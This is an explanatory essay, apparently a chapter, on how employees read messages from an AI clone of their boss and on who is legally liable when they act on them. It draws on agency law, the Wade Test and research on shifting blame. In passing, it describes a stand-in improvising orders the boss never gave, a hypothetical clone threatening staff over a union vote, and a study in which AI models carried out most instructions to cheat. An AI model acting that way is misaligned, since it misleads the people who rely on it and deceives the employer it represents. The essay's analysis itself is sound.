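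Armstrong, in *Should you build an AI clone of your CEO?*, urges leadership teams to treat a synthetic voice as a "liability surface". The parking-lot case is the best legal support for that view. The customer handed over her keys because everything looked as it had on earlier visits, and the company had created that routine. A supplier could argue that Ana's firm had taught suppliers to trust an artificial Ana by sending them to its stand-in, and should have expected somebody to imitate it.

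The firm would reply that it had vouched only for its own stand-in. Every firm that takes orders by email teaches its suppliers to trust email, and nobody thinks this makes it responsible for every forged message. Criminals also don't need an official stand-in to copy. Those who deceived Arup's employee on a call imitated people, not an approved AI double.

The firm's reply seems right if habit is all the supplier can point to. The supplier's case becomes much stronger if the firm also removed a way to tell the genuine stand-in from a fake, for example by letting the stand-in contact suppliers from changing numbers or by telling suppliers not to ring Ana to confirm. It would be stronger still if the firm had heard about an earlier fake and warned nobody, as in *Bile*.

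Suppose a fake stand-in orders the €38,000 of parts and asks the supplier to deliver them to a new warehouse, where they disappear. The supplier spent €31,000 to make and deliver them. If the firm had told suppliers not to ring Ana, a court that divided the loss by fault might make the firm pay part of that €31,000. But the supplier would probably bear a large share, because the unfamiliar address should have worried it, just as the changed bank details should have worried the buyer in *Arrow*. If the firm had always told suppliers to confirm any new address by phone, and this supplier failed to do so, the firm should owe nothing.

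## How subordinates read messages sent in a superior's name

Ana Brandt's AI stand-in sent Tomas a message telling him to cancel a contract. He had to decide without legal advice whether it was an order from Ana, a suggestion, or something the software had made up. He cancelled the contract, which cost the firm €12,000.

An employee in Tomas's position can make two opposite errors. One is over-reading, or taking an answer that the stand-in improvised as an order from the boss. The other is discounting, or ignoring a real instruction because it came through the stand-in. Suppose Ana had decided to drop the other company and had used the stand-in to tell Tomas. If he had dismissed the message as chatbot talk and the contract had renewed itself, his discounting would have committed the firm to another year with a company Ana had decided to drop.

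Bosses sent instructions through other people long before software could do it, and some of the best evidence on how that goes wrong comes from the military.

### Orders that pass through other people

US Army commanders write a statement of intent explaining what an operation has to achieve, so that subordinates can still act sensibly when the plan breaks down. In *Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems*, Shattuck and Woods used a simulation with four active-duty battalions to test how well this works.

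Each battalion commander received an order to defend an area and had a week to write a battalion order that included a statement of intent. The four company commanders one level below then had a week to write their own orders and brief them back. Next, the researchers wrote two situation reports for each battalion in which events departed from the plan. In one, the companies could no longer carry out their own task but could still help achieve the battalion's aim. In the other, they had finished their task easily and had to choose what to do next. The researchers asked each battalion commander what the company commanders should do, and asked the company commanders what they would do. The battalion commander then compared the answers.

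Sixteen company commanders made two decisions each. The battalion commanders thought that 17 of the 32 decisions (53%) matched what they had wanted. The researchers excluded six of these. Three matched only by luck, because the company commander had misread the situation. The other three differed substantially from the battalion commander's own answer, but the battalion commander had accepted them as the right sort of thinking. That left 11 matches, or 34%.

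The 53% better indicates whether a boss will be satisfied, and the 34% whether the subordinate understood. Both are low for trained officers who had the intent in writing and had already briefed their boss on their plans. They had worked for their battalion commanders for between a week and 21 months, but those who had served longer did not seem to do better. The company commanders who got it right tended to go back to the written statement of intent, while those who got it wrong generally did not. Some of this second group stuck to their original task after it had stopped making sense, and a few refused to act without more information.

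The sample was small, and the researchers deliberately chose moments when the plan no longer applied, so these results don't mean that soldiers misunderstand two orders in three. But an employee is most likely to consult the boss, or the boss's stand-in, at such moments. Tomas would have had little reason to ask about a contract that was running as planned.

A stand-in adds another round of interpretation, because it has to work out what Ana would want before Tomas works out what its reply means. If each step were right 80% of the time, and the errors were unrelated, both would be right only 64% of the time.

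A subordinate who is unsure what a message means can ask the superior. During an exercise at the army's training centre in California, a brigade commander wrote a long statement of intent that was mostly a list of tasks for each unit, and one of his battalion commanders still had to ask what his own mission was. The brigade commander told him which job the rest of the plan depended on, and that short reply was probably clearer than the document. An employee who asks an AI stand-in the same question will also get a short, clear reply, but it may be a guess about the boss's priorities.

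### How a hint hardens as people repeat it

Messages also change as people pass them on. In a 1932 book, the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett described experiments in which people retold a story along a chain, each working from the previous person's version. The story grew shorter and more conventional. No one in the chains was anyone else's boss, so the experiments don't show whether rank reduces or increases the distortion.

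Another experiment shows how people can remember an order that nobody gave. Barr and Kelly (1997), in *Nonverbal Factors in Understanding and Remembering Indirect Requests*, showed 16 students short films in which one flatmate hinted to another that he wanted something. In one film, he remarked that a bottle was not a twist-off. The students then listed US states for five minutes before the researchers asked them to write down the speaker's exact words.

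Some students wrote down a request that the man in the film had never made, such as "Can I have the bottle opener?" They did this in 6% of cases when he had pointed at the object he wanted, in 10% when he had both pointed and looked at it, and never when he had done neither. Each student saw three films of each kind, so the whole effect comes from about eight false memories. The result is still striking because the students were trying to recall exact words from a few minutes earlier, whereas an employee who tells a colleague on Thursday what the boss wanted on Monday is usually trying to convey the gist.

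Suppose Ana's stand-in tells Tomas that a contract "looks expensive". Tomas tells a colleague that Ana is unhappy with it, and the colleague tells the other company that Ana wants to end it. Nobody has lied, and the stand-in never gave an instruction. One advantage of the stand-in over a human deputy is that Tomas can forward its original text, but this helps only if he does so instead of summarising it.

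### Why people hear orders in casual remarks

Rank affects how people understand a remark. If a manager asks an employee, "Has the mail come yet?", the employee may well go and check, whereas the same words from a colleague sound more like a question. Barr and Kelly use this example to explain a 1994 finding by the psychologist Thomas Holtgraves that people are more inclined to hear an implied request when the speaker has higher status.

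Holtgraves explains in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that powerful people have the right to direct others, so listeners expect directions from them and recognise their remarks as directions more quickly. He quotes Alexander Vindman, an army officer who testified to Congress in Donald Trump's first impeachment, as saying that in military culture a polite request from a senior is "to be taken as an order".

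Subordinates can act on a superior's remark that was not meant as a request. *Leaders, Stop Creating Chaos! Your Words Carry Weight!* (Byerly, 2025) retells a story about Dwight Eisenhower, who commanded the Allied forces in Europe. Shortly after the Second World War, Eisenhower said wistfully that he wondered how his son John was doing. The next day John turned up at headquarters, because somebody had treated the remark as an order. A family anecdote from Eisenhower's granddaughter can't show how often this happens, but it does show that staff can over-read a remark even when they know exactly who made it.

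A stand-in produces far more remarks than a general does. Jeremy Allaire, the chief executive of Circle, which has more than 1,000 staff, built an AI version of himself. If each employee asked it one question a week, it would write over 50,000 replies a year in his style, and he would not have thought about any of them before they went out. Even if staff mistook only one in 1,000 of these improvised remarks for his wishes, they would do so about 50 times a year.

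A person thinking aloud can also correct a misunderstanding immediately. A manager who sees an employee reach for a notebook can say, "Don't do anything about that yet." A stand-in may receive no sign that the employee is about to act unless the employee types it.

Gestures also affect whether people take a remark as a request. In Barr and Kelly's other experiment, 16 students watched the same kind of films and wrote down what they would do in the listener's place. They treated the remark as a request 40% of the time when the speaker kept his hands still and made normal eye contact, and 71% of the time when he pointed at the object. Readers of a text-only stand-in can't see gestures, so they have to rely more on the name at the top of the message and on what they already expect. If software generates a video avatar's nod or wave, viewers may see an intention in it that nobody had. The flatmate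 films did not test software-generated gestures, and both characters had equal rank.

### What 23 people imagined

The research closest to Tomas's situation is about people's expectations rather than their past behavior. Hu and colleagues ran six two-hour workshops on what they call "manager clone agents", with a total of 13 managers and 10 workers. Most participants were 30 or younger. Each recalled real occasions when a manager's presence or absence had mattered, then spent 15 minutes writing a story about a future workplace where a clone took the manager's place. The other participants responded as characters in the story.

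Two of the 23 participants, both managers, thought a clone would have more authority than a human deputy. A design manager said it would still be "your leader's clone, not another person who might distort information". A manager of software testers agreed that it would seem more representative than another member of staff, but was talking about official statements and meetings where the boss addresses everyone, which are tasks for a scripted stand-in.

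The design manager's reasoning doesn't apply well to a stand-in that answers questions. The stand-in can avoid a deputy's office politics, but it still has to infer what the boss would want in a case the boss hasn't considered. The company commanders had to do the same, and they often got it wrong without meaning to distort anything.

Two workers, a designer at a car manufacturer and a member of an editorial team, said they could not tell whether a message came from the manager or the clone, or whether the clone was passing on their own contributions faithfully. Another worker drew a storyboard about an employee's frustration with a clone that had no memory of a past conversation. Such gaps can also cause misunderstandings. If Tomas and Ana agreed over lunch to keep the contract, and Tomas later asks Ana's stand-in about it, he may mistake its answer for a change of mind when the software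 has no record of their agreement.

The workshop comments don't support a prediction that employees will obey a clone because it has the boss's authority and they can't tell it from the boss. Two managers talked about authority and two workers talked about confusion, and all four were discussing machines that existed only in their stories.

Other participants described something close to over-reading. The software manager warned that workers might panic if a clone mentioned that cash was tight. A renewable energy manager worried that a small misreading by the clone could send a team in the opposite direction, and that the team's work would be wasted when the real manager overruled it. Another manager wanted her team to be able to ask her clone whether she was "okay with certain decisions". She planned to agree on the limits beforehand, but a team that gets used to asking a clone for approval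 is likely to read approval into more of its answers.

Some participants also suggested they would take a clone, or the manager who sent it, less seriously. A designer in healthcare said he would leave a clone's presentation of results running in the background, as he might a video call with his camera and microphone off. The member of the editorial team asked why he should respect a manager who could not be bothered to work with him. Several participants thought workers would take a clone's presence at a small meeting as a sign that their work was unimportant.

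The participants also expected trust in the clone to depend on trust in the manager. They thought people who got on well with a manager would be more open with the clone than with an anonymous chatbot. If they are right, a team that trusts Ana may act on whatever her stand-in tells them, while a team that thinks she is avoiding them may ignore even the instructions she approved herself.

A manager in education suggested labelling clones by rank. Nobody would pay attention to a clone below "Gold" level, but once it reached Gold, people could carry out any command it gave. Such a simple label could easily replace one error with the other, because staff would discount a sensible instruction the day before a clone's promotion and read too much into a careless answer the day after.

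Workshops like these are useful for finding out which problems to test, but they do not show what staff would do. Participants had no deadline, no contract to cancel and no real boss who might be angry with them. The researchers encouraged them to go beyond present-day technology and did not treat their exaggerations as predictions. They also put managers and workers in the same room. Although they rotated the speaking order and encouraged workers to challenge the managers, a worker might still hesitate to admit in front of managers that he ignores his own boss's messages.

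### Can employees recognise their own chief executive?

*The Wade Test* (Choudhury, Vanneste and Zohrehvand, 2024) reports an experiment at a technology company with about 800 employees. The researchers trained an AI system on the chief executive's earlier communications and tested whether employees could tell its answers from his. The test is named after him. According to *How Would We Feel If The CEO We Thought We Were Talking*, the researchers chose ten questions from a session in which new employees could ask the chief executive anything, and collected an answer to each from him and from the bot. They invited the whole company to guess which was which, and 105 people took part. About 90% of them had worked there for at least three years.

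The subordinates were right 59% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Someone could get that score by recognising 18 of every 100 answers and guessing the rest. Most of the subordinates had years of experience of the chief executive's style, but it helped them only a little.

According to the same account of the experiment, employees correctly identified 61% of the boss's real answers and 57% of the bot's. In their own summary, the researchers put the figure for the bot's answers at 59%, so the breakdown may not be exact. If it is roughly right, employees attributed 43% of the bot's answers to the boss and 39% of the boss's answers to the bot. Such confusion could lead some employees to give a bot's improvised answer the boss's authority, and others to doubt something he had actually written.

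Employees also rated answers as less helpful when they believed the bot had written them, whoever the real author was. That result is hard to interpret on its own. Employees may have disliked an answer because they thought the bot wrote it, or they may have received a poor answer and concluded the bot must have written it.

The researchers tried to separate these explanations with a second study. They showed a general audience answers that chief executives had given in public and AI imitations of those answers, with labels that were sometimes wrong. People rated an answer as less helpful if it was labeled as AI, even when a chief executive had given it, so the label itself causes some of the drop in ratings.

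Neither study tested whether people would follow an instruction. An employee can find a message unhelpful and still act on it. The participating employees were volunteers, about 13% of the company, and may have been unusually interested in AI or the chief executive. Language models have also improved a great deal since 2024, so employees today might score below 59%.

The second study raises a problem for firms that want to be honest. Telling employees that a stand-in is AI should make them less likely to mistake its improvised answers for the boss's own, but it could also make them take less notice when the stand-in passes on a decision the boss actually made.

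### Bosses who write with AI

Some managers use AI to help write messages that they send themselves. In a study published in 2025 by Anthony Coman and Peter Cardon, 1,100 professionals read versions of a congratulatory message and learned whether the amount of AI help was low, medium or high. According to the University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?*, 83% thought the supervisor was sincere when the supervisor had used little help, but only 40% to 52% did when the supervisor had used a lot. The proportion who found the message professional also fell, from 95% to between 69% and 73%.

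Participants were more forgiving of their own use of AI. Cardon's explanation, quoted in USC Marshall's *AI-Assisted Emails May Put Trustworthiness at Risk in Workplace Communications*, is that people assume they check their own emails carefully but imagine that a manager did not want to take the time.

The drop in sincerity is large, but the researchers made it easy to be suspicious by highlighting the passages that AI had written or edited. An ordinary email has no such highlighting, and Cardon noted that people in earlier research had struggled to tell AI text from human text. According to the University of Florida's article, employees can often detect AI writing. This study could not show that, since participants did not have to detect anything, and the 59% in the Wade Test suggests that the claim is too strong.

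The kind of message also matters. Congratulations mean little if the sender wasn't sincere, but an instruction to cancel a contract can be valid even if the manager felt nothing while writing it. Cardon's other research found that workers tolerate AI in routine messages and object more to its use in those that need emotional effort, such as a performance review or a note of sympathy. On that evidence, employees would be more likely to discount praise from Ana's stand-in than its instructions about purchasing.

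A manager who uses AI to write an email still decides to send it, so the employee knows that the manager wanted to say something of the kind. But a stand-in can reply on its own, and Ana may not even know that hers has answered Tomas. Employees who understood this would have a better reason to be suspicious than the people in Coman and Cardon's study did. They might also mind less, if they had chosen to ask the stand-in because it was quicker than waiting for their manager.

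### Instructions from a machine

Evidence on obedience to machines is more relevant, though it concerns AI supervisors in general. *Employees adhere more to unethical instructions from human than AI supervisors* (2024) reports four experiments in which 1,701 people were more willing to follow unethical instructions from a human than from an AI. The researchers examined whether this was because of how much of a mind people saw in the supervisor.

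That looks like discounting, which was welcome in this case, but it may not carry over to stand-ins. The machines in these experiments did not imitate the participants' own bosses, whereas a stand-in uses the name of someone with a mind, a memory and influence over the employee's pay. Employees might treat it as software and resist, or they might think of Ana and comply. An instruction to cancel a contract also looks like an ordinary part of the job, so it gives people less reason to look for a way out than an unethical instruction does.

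A more direct test would compare the same instruction from a person and from an avatar. Juenke, Petri and colleagues have designed three such experiments but have not yet reported results in their paper. One would compare human and AI leaders who communicate by text, and another would do the same with avatars. The third would vary whether the AI avatar looks experienced or inexperienced, and formal or casual. They expect the effect on compliance to depend on whether people feel that somebody is present and whether they accept the leader as legitimate. These experiments would not show how employees respond to an avatar with the face of someone they have worked with for years.

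### Reports from firms that use clones

Companies that have built clones of their executives have so far said more about why they built them than about how employees treat the clones' answers. Those reasons affect what employees expect.

According to HR Grapevine, David Sandström of Klarna wanted his AI double to be a "venting machine" that would keep anger about budget cuts from raising tensions in meetings or internal message channels. Employees who call it to complain are not waiting for instructions, so they seem unlikely to read too much into its replies unless it starts making promises. The arrangement itself encourages them to discount those replies, since they may reasonably doubt that Sandström will ever hear what they said.

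*CEOs are making AI versions of themselves and they keep confusing employees* quotes an adviser to Guillaume Meyzenq, chief executive of the footwear company Salomon, as saying that people across the company have questions for Meyzenq and he doesn't have time to answer them all. Employees go to an AI clone of him because they want to know what he thinks. If an employee asks whether he would prefer to launch a shoe in March or May and the clone answers "March", the employee may reorganise a factory schedule around a preference Meyzenq has never expressed.

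At Uber, employees rehearse presentations with an AI version of the chief executive before they meet the real one. This use is safer because they soon learn in the meeting whether the clone was right. They may still be annoyed if they removed slides on the clone's advice and then hear that the chief executive wanted to see them.

Reports like these come largely from executives and their advisers, who are badly placed to notice either error. An employee who reads too much into a clone's message may never learn that the boss didn't mean it that way. If the team ignores an instruction because it sounds like chatbot talk, the boss may just think the team is slow. To detect these errors, a firm would have to compare what the clone wrote, what the employee did next and what the boss wanted. The army study made a similar comparison, which would not be hard to repeat in an office.

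### What makes each error more likely

We can reasonably guess from the evidence when employees will over-read. The risk should rise with the difference in rank, because people listen for directions from those above them. It should also rise when the boss is hard to reach, since the employee cannot easily check, and when the stand-in answers where the boss normally gives orders. Tomas is probably more likely to read "cancel it" as an order in Ana's usual message thread than on a training page with a cartoon of her.

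A realistic face may add to the effect. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Humanlike AI* describes a study in which white-collar workers in Switzerland wore headsets and met three types of AI agent in a virtual office, ranging from a text display to humanlike colleagues. The study examined the workers' emotional responses, not whether they would obey. Still, an employee may find a box of text easier to ignore than something that looks like the boss. Some participants in the manager-clone workshops preferred a cartoon or a glowing ball because it seemed less deceptive.

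People may well also check a stand-in's answers less once it has become a normal part of the office, but the evidence for this is weak. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports that managers found 18% fewer errors when the researchers described an AI system as an employee, though the study is mainly relevant to how people share out blame. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that the overall differences were not statistically significant and that a large difference appeared only among managers whose organisations already had "AI employees".

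Employees are probably more likely to discount a message when it has a prominent AI label, when it calls for sincerity, or when they think the boss is using the stand-in to avoid them. A bad record would have the same effect. If Ana has overruled her stand-in twice, Tomas will probably wait to hear from her before acting on its third message, even if she approved it.

What the employee wants to hear probably matters too, although these studies did not test it. If Tomas asks the stand-in for money to visit a supplier in Lisbon and it agrees, he may book the flight and say that Ana approved it. If it refuses, he may decide that it is only a chatbot and ask Ana. He would be over-reading the approval and discounting the refusal, each time to his own advantage. The narrator of one workshop story went further, working out the goals of an AI boss called "Georgebot" and using them to get his team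 more money.

All this makes it hard to solve the problem by telling employees to be more careful. Suppose a stand-in sends 100 messages that sound like instructions, and Ana approved only 10 of them. If employees act on everything, they carry out 90 orders she never gave. If the firm warns them and they start to ignore eight messages in ten, without being able to tell which are genuine, they still carry out 18 false orders and miss eight real ones. General suspicion reduces one error but increases the other, and employees can avoid both only if they can tell which messages Ana approved.

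Tomas had no such way. The message used his boss's name, and the firm had told staff to ask the stand-in anything they would ask her. It was also a plain instruction, so he didn't have to infer an order from a hint. Nearly everything in his situation encouraged him to treat it as Ana's decision. The €12,000 penalty, if he knew about it, was the main thing that might have stopped him, because an employee who sees that an order will be expensive has a good reason to call and check.

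## When an employee acts on the stand-in's instruction

Tomas took the stand-in's message as an order from Ana Brandt and cancelled the contract. His belief also matters to outsiders, because an employee who reasonably believes the firm wants him to do something usually has actual authority to do it. If staff tend to treat whatever a stand-in tells them as coming from the boss, the stand-in can commit the firm through them without contacting anyone outside it.

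### How a belief becomes authority

Tomas and Ana are both agents of the firm. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) reprints section 2.02 of the Restatement, which explains how to judge an agent's belief about what the principal wants. If Tomas knows what the firm means by an instruction, that meaning applies. Otherwise, the instruction means what a reasonable person in his position would take it to mean, given the context, the facts he has notice of and his duty of loyalty to the firm. Authority to cancel the contract includes implied authority to fill in the other company's cancellation form, but not to buy a different service from that company instead.

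The belief must also rest on the principal's manifestations, as Open Casebook's *Actual Authority* (2024) points out. Ana told Tomas nothing, but his principal is the firm, which told its staff to ask the stand-in anything they would ask Ana. The firm also ran the system that sent the message, so on the tool view the message was the firm's own.

The stand-in has no authority of its own, but the firm can still give Tomas authority through it, much as a yard's owner gives drivers permission to enter by putting up a sign that reads "Deliveries at rear gate". The €10,000 cap doesn't change this, because it applied to orders and Tomas could not see it.

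No court appears to have decided whether an AI system's message can give an employee actual authority. The firm could argue, as it could against the supplier, that asking the stand-in a question is different from taking orders from it. But staff go to Ana for decisions as well as information, and the firm never told them that the stand-in could provide only information.

### When the employee has to ask first

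DeMott (2015), the reporter in charge of drafting the Restatement, writes in *Defining agency and its scope* that an agent has to interpret instructions as he reasonably understands the principal would wish at the time he acts. The timing matters because the software may be working from old emails. If Ana said at Monday's meeting that the firm could not manage without this contract, and on Tuesday the stand-in told Tomas to cancel it, he would have good reason to think the stand-in did not know what she had said, and he would have to check with her.

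The evidence that people interpret a superior's remarks as orders would help Tomas show that his reading was normal, but a common mistake can still be unreasonable if a two-minute call would have prevented it. A reasonable employee will do more to check an instruction when an error would be more harmful or harder to undo. Tomas could cancel a €20 magazine subscription on the stand-in's word alone, but he should check with Ana in person before ending the firm's only supply of a critical part.

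How the employee got the answer also matters. Someone who rewords a refused request for a new laptop until the stand-in agrees can't reasonably treat the last answer as what the firm wants. They are in much the same position as the customer who haggled with a shop's chatbot for an hour.

Kenny Pyle, an analyst at SHRM, a professional body for human resources workers, has asked whom an employee should follow if a chief executive's clone and a manager give different advice. Section 2.02 does not rank them. But an employee who has heard both knows that at least one is probably wrong about what the firm wants, so he cannot pick the answer he prefers. He should ask what the firm wants and, until he gets an answer, follow whichever course is easier to reverse.

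### Bonuses, leave and overtime

Tomas is the firm's agent when he acts for it, but he is the third party when he claims a bonus from it. He can then rely on apparent authority much as a supplier can, except that he knows more about the firm's internal rules and can't ignore that knowledge.

Employers can bind themselves through what an executive tells staff. In August 2008, the head of the investment bank Dresdner Kleinwort announced a guaranteed minimum bonus pool of €400 million at a staff meeting, which the bank broadcast on its intranet. The bank later cut most of the bonuses by 90%. In 2013 the English Court of Appeal ruled that the promise was binding. The result would probably have been the same if the bank had used a scripted stand-in to read out the same approved announcement.

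An employee has a much weaker claim when the stand-in improvises a promise. Suppose it tells Tomas that he will get €500 if he finishes an audit by Friday, and he works all week to do it. He has a fair claim if directors at the firm often give small rewards. He has almost none if the staff handbook requires written approval from human resources for every bonus, or if the promise was for €50,000. He would also have trouble in many common-law countries if the stand-in promised the €500 as thanks for an audit he had already finished, because he would have given nothing in return.

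In *Minard v. ITC Deltacom* (2006), an American employer told a worker that she qualified for medical leave under federal law. After she took time off for surgery, the employer discovered that she did not qualify because it had too few staff near her workplace. A federal appeals court held that the employer could lose the right to deny her eligibility if she had reasonably relied on its statement to her detriment. An employee who booked surgery after the stand-in approved her leave could make the same argument, but she might not be able to show that she relied on the approval if she would have had the operation that week anyway.

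Overtime pay depends less on promises, because US federal law requires an employer to pay for work that it knew or had reason to believe an employee was doing, even if its own rules ban unapproved overtime. If an employee on $20 an hour has already worked 40 hours in a week and the stand-in asks her to stay for four more, she should get time and a half for those hours, or $120. The firm could not easily defend itself by saying that no manager knew she was there, because its own system had asked her to stay.

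No court appears to have ruled on any of these claims in a case where an AI stand-in gave the approval. Most firms will probably pay ordinary amounts, because arguing with an employee over $120 costs more than paying her.

### Labour and discrimination law

A supervisor's statement can also break the law even if it promises nothing. Under the US National Labor Relations Act, an employer may be responsible for a statement it never authorised. The board that enforces the act considers whether employees would reasonably think the speaker represented management. Suppose Ana's stand-in tells staff that the factory will close if they vote for a union. The board would have strong grounds to treat this as the firm's threat, since the firm had presented the stand-in as a way to find out what a director thinks. The firm could not rely on its good intentions, because this kind of violation generally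 depends on whether the words would tend to intimidate employees.

Intent matters more in American discrimination law. Suppose an employee tells the stand-in that she is pregnant, and it tells her to forget about a promotion. If Ana had written that, the employee could use it as evidence of why Ana later turned her down. The firm could argue that the stand-in has no motives and that Ana never saw the exchange. That argument might work if Ana made the decision independently, but it would be unconvincing if the stand-in had drawn up the shortlist. The argument would also be weaker in Britain, where an employer can discriminate directly without any bad motive.

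The US Supreme Court holds an employer automatically liable when a supervisor's harassment leads to something like a dismissal or demotion, and it defines a supervisor as a person the employer has empowered to make such decisions. A court could therefore hold that software is not a supervisor and ask only whether the firm was careless in failing to stop the harassment. It could instead treat the stand-in's messages as the firm's own conduct, as the Hamm court did with a clinic's chatbot.

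The closest American ruling so far came in July 2024, when a federal judge in California allowed a job applicant to pursue a claim that Workday, a vendor whose software screens applications, was legally an agent of the employers that used it. That early ruling was about a company, and it doesn't decide whether a stand-in's remarks to staff count as a supervisor's.

### Who people blame when someone delegates

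Even if the law makes the firm pay, colleagues and managers will still decide for themselves who was at fault. In Hu and colleagues' workshops on manager clones, both managers and workers were anxious about accountability, and experiments on delegation suggest they had reason to be.

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, put students in Zurich into groups of four to share 20 points, each worth 3 Swiss francs. The first player could choose a fair split of five points each, choose an unfair split of nine each for the first two players and one each for the others, or let the second player decide. One of the two players who stood to lose could then spend a point to take up to seven points from the others. In another version, the first player could leave the decision to a computerised die, which everyone knew had a 40% chance of producing the unfair split.

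| Who chose the unfair split | Average points taken from the first player | Average points taken from the second player |
|---|---|---|
| First player | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| Second player, after the first delegated | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| First player, in the version with a die | 4.64 | 0.35 |
| Die, after the first player delegated | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Delegating to a person reduced the first player's punishment by about 70%, compared with only about a third for delegating to a die. First players seem to have expected this, since 17% of them delegated to the second player when there was no punishment and 56% did when the losers could punish.

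A stand-in falls between the person and the die. Like the die, it can't lose points, but it writes as if it had considered the matter, which may make it easier to blame than a die. Based on these results, Ana could expect to escape some blame by saying "that was the clone", though less than if she had left the decision to a human deputy.

The game has no player who, like Tomas, carries out somebody else's choice. *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (Oexl, 2013) comes closer, with an experiment in which an intermediary could choose only between two unfair outcomes. The intermediary still received more punishment than when the first player chose one of those outcomes directly, and the first player received less. Tomas might similarly get the blame for a cancellation even if he decided only whether to send the notice on Tuesday or Wednesday.

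Sending a messenger can also backfire. In Garofalo and Rott's *Shifting blame?*, either the decision maker or a spokesperson told people how much money they would get. When blame could be shifted, people punished both the decision maker and the spokesperson more often and more heavily if the spokesperson announced an unfair decision. The researchers traced this to the way spokespeople delivered the news. A manager who has a cheerful avatar announce budget cuts may well have the same problem.

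### What changes when the other party is an AI

Studies of AI suggest that people put much of the blame on whichever human is closely involved, although the details of the task matter. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave people in Britain and the United States a story about an AI system that hacked bank accounts. When a user had told it only to make money, participants gave the AI an average blame rating of 73.7 out of 100 and the user 49.7. When the user had told it to hack the accounts, the AI's rating fell to 47.4 and the user's rose to 86.7.

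The researchers then swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and a person did the hacking. Participants consistently judged the person to be more of a cause than the AI, even when the AI had specified the hacking. This finding counts against Tomas. However, a person told by a computer to hack a bank should obviously refuse, whereas cancelling contracts is a normal part of purchasing.

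Two other studies had similar findings. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), people attributed more responsibility for a bad outcome to a human who worked with an AI than to one who worked with another human. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants considered someone more responsible for following an AI's advice than for following a human's. But they did not punish the person any more, so the difference may not much affect what happens to an employee.

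The most relevant evidence for a dispute comes from *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), in which 199 Americans acted as jurors and divided the fault for harm involving generative AI among the victim, the company that deployed the system, its user and the AI itself. About 36% gave the AI some of the fault. The researchers then explained that an AI cannot bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. In between 27% and 73% of these cases, depending on how the researchers calculated it, some of the AI's share moved to the victim or the user.

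The same could happen in an internal investigation. Suppose a panel at Ana's firm thinks the stand-in was 60% to blame and Tomas 40%. Because the panel can't discipline software, it may come to treat Tomas as wholly responsible. The firm should bear the stand-in's 60%, because it chose the system and told staff to use it.

A manager can also use vague instructions to distance herself from what a machine does. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 experiments that measured cheating, not blame. In the first two, people reported ten die rolls and earned more for higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, and about 75% when they had to give a machine an exact rule for each number. Only about 15% were honest when they could turn a dial from "maximize accuracy" towards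 "maximize profit" and let the machine work out the rest.

In a later experiment, people wrote instructions in ordinary language. Across the die-roll task and a similar one about tax, human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, while four AI models carried out about 60% to 95%. Those models are old, so the exact rates probably don't describe current systems. The dial results are more useful here because they are about people. If Ana had set her stand-in to "cut costs wherever possible", she could not fairly disown it just because she had never mentioned this contract.

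None of these experiments used a clone of somebody's boss. A clone's name and face could keep more of the blame on the manager, since they remind its readers of her. But if she disowns the clone, some of the blame will probably move to the employee who trusted it. She also can't cancel the employee's authority afterward, because his authority depends on what he reasonably believed when he acted.

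### Tomas and the €12,000

Suppose the contract was for machine maintenance at €2,000 a month and had nine months left. The firm could end it early by giving notice and paying €12,000. Tomas managed the contract and regularly dealt with the maintenance company.

On the original facts, the cancellation probably stands. The firm had told Tomas to use the stand-in as he would use Ana, the message was a clear instruction, and the contract was part of his job, so he had actual authority to give notice. The maintenance company could also rely on apparent authority, since it was used to dealing with him. The firm can ask the company to disregard the notice, but the company doesn't have to agree.

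The contract's terms make Tomas's belief more reasonable. Ending the contract costs €12,000 but saves €18,000 in fees, so a purchasing director who no longer needed the service might well have ended it. If only one month had been left, the firm would have paid €12,000 to save €2,000, and Tomas should have suspected a mistake and called Ana.

The firm has to pay the €12,000. It can recover money from the vendor only if the vendor broke a promise about the software. Ana owes nothing unless her own carelessness caused the message. Tomas owes nothing because he acted within his actual authority, as section 8.09 of the American Law Institute's Restatement requires of an agent.

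Suppose the firm had told Tomas to confirm every cancellation with Ana, and he didn't. He could not reasonably believe that the firm wanted him to go ahead without her, so he had no actual authority. The cancellation would probably still stand, because the maintenance company did not know about the rule and had no reason to doubt him. The firm would pay the €12,000 and could in theory claim it from Tomas, within the limits employment law sets on claims against careless staff. If the contract itself required Ana's signature for any cancellation, the notice would have no effect, so the contract would continue and the firm would not owe the €12,000.

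The case is hardest if Tomas confirmed the cancellation with the stand-in instead of Ana. The firm had told him to confirm cancellations with Ana, and also to ask the stand-in anything he would ask her. If the confirmation rule was three years old and the firm launched the stand-in last month, he could reasonably think that the stand-in was now allowed to confirm things for her. If the firm had introduced the rule after launching the stand-in, or had told him to phone her, he should have realised that it wanted Ana herself to decide.

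Whether the firm can discipline Tomas depends on where he works. Most American employees work "at will", so their employer can dismiss them even for an honest and reasonable mistake, as long as the reason isn't one the law forbids. In Britain and Germany, employees with protection against dismissal can make the firm justify dismissing them. The firm would struggle to do that on the original facts, because Tomas did what it had told him. If he had ignored a clear rule to phone Ana, a warning would be fair, but dismissal for a first mistake would probably be too harsh. If he had confirmed with the stand-in because the two instructions conflicted, the firm should rewrite the instructions rather than discipline him.

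He could also have got into trouble by ignoring the message. Section 8.09 requires an agent to follow lawful instructions from the principal and from "persons designated by the principal". If Ana had decided to end the contract and used the stand-in to tell him, the instruction was hers, and he could not ignore it just because it came through the stand-in. If the stand-in had made the instruction up, nobody had decided to end the contract, and the firm would have little reason to complain that he ignored it.

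Since Tomas could not tell which of these was true, the sensible course was to ring Ana before doing either. The firm should not discipline him for the hour that might take, even if the instruction turned out to be genuine. Disciplining him would teach his colleagues to act on the next message without checking.

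## Setting limits on a stand-in and proving them later

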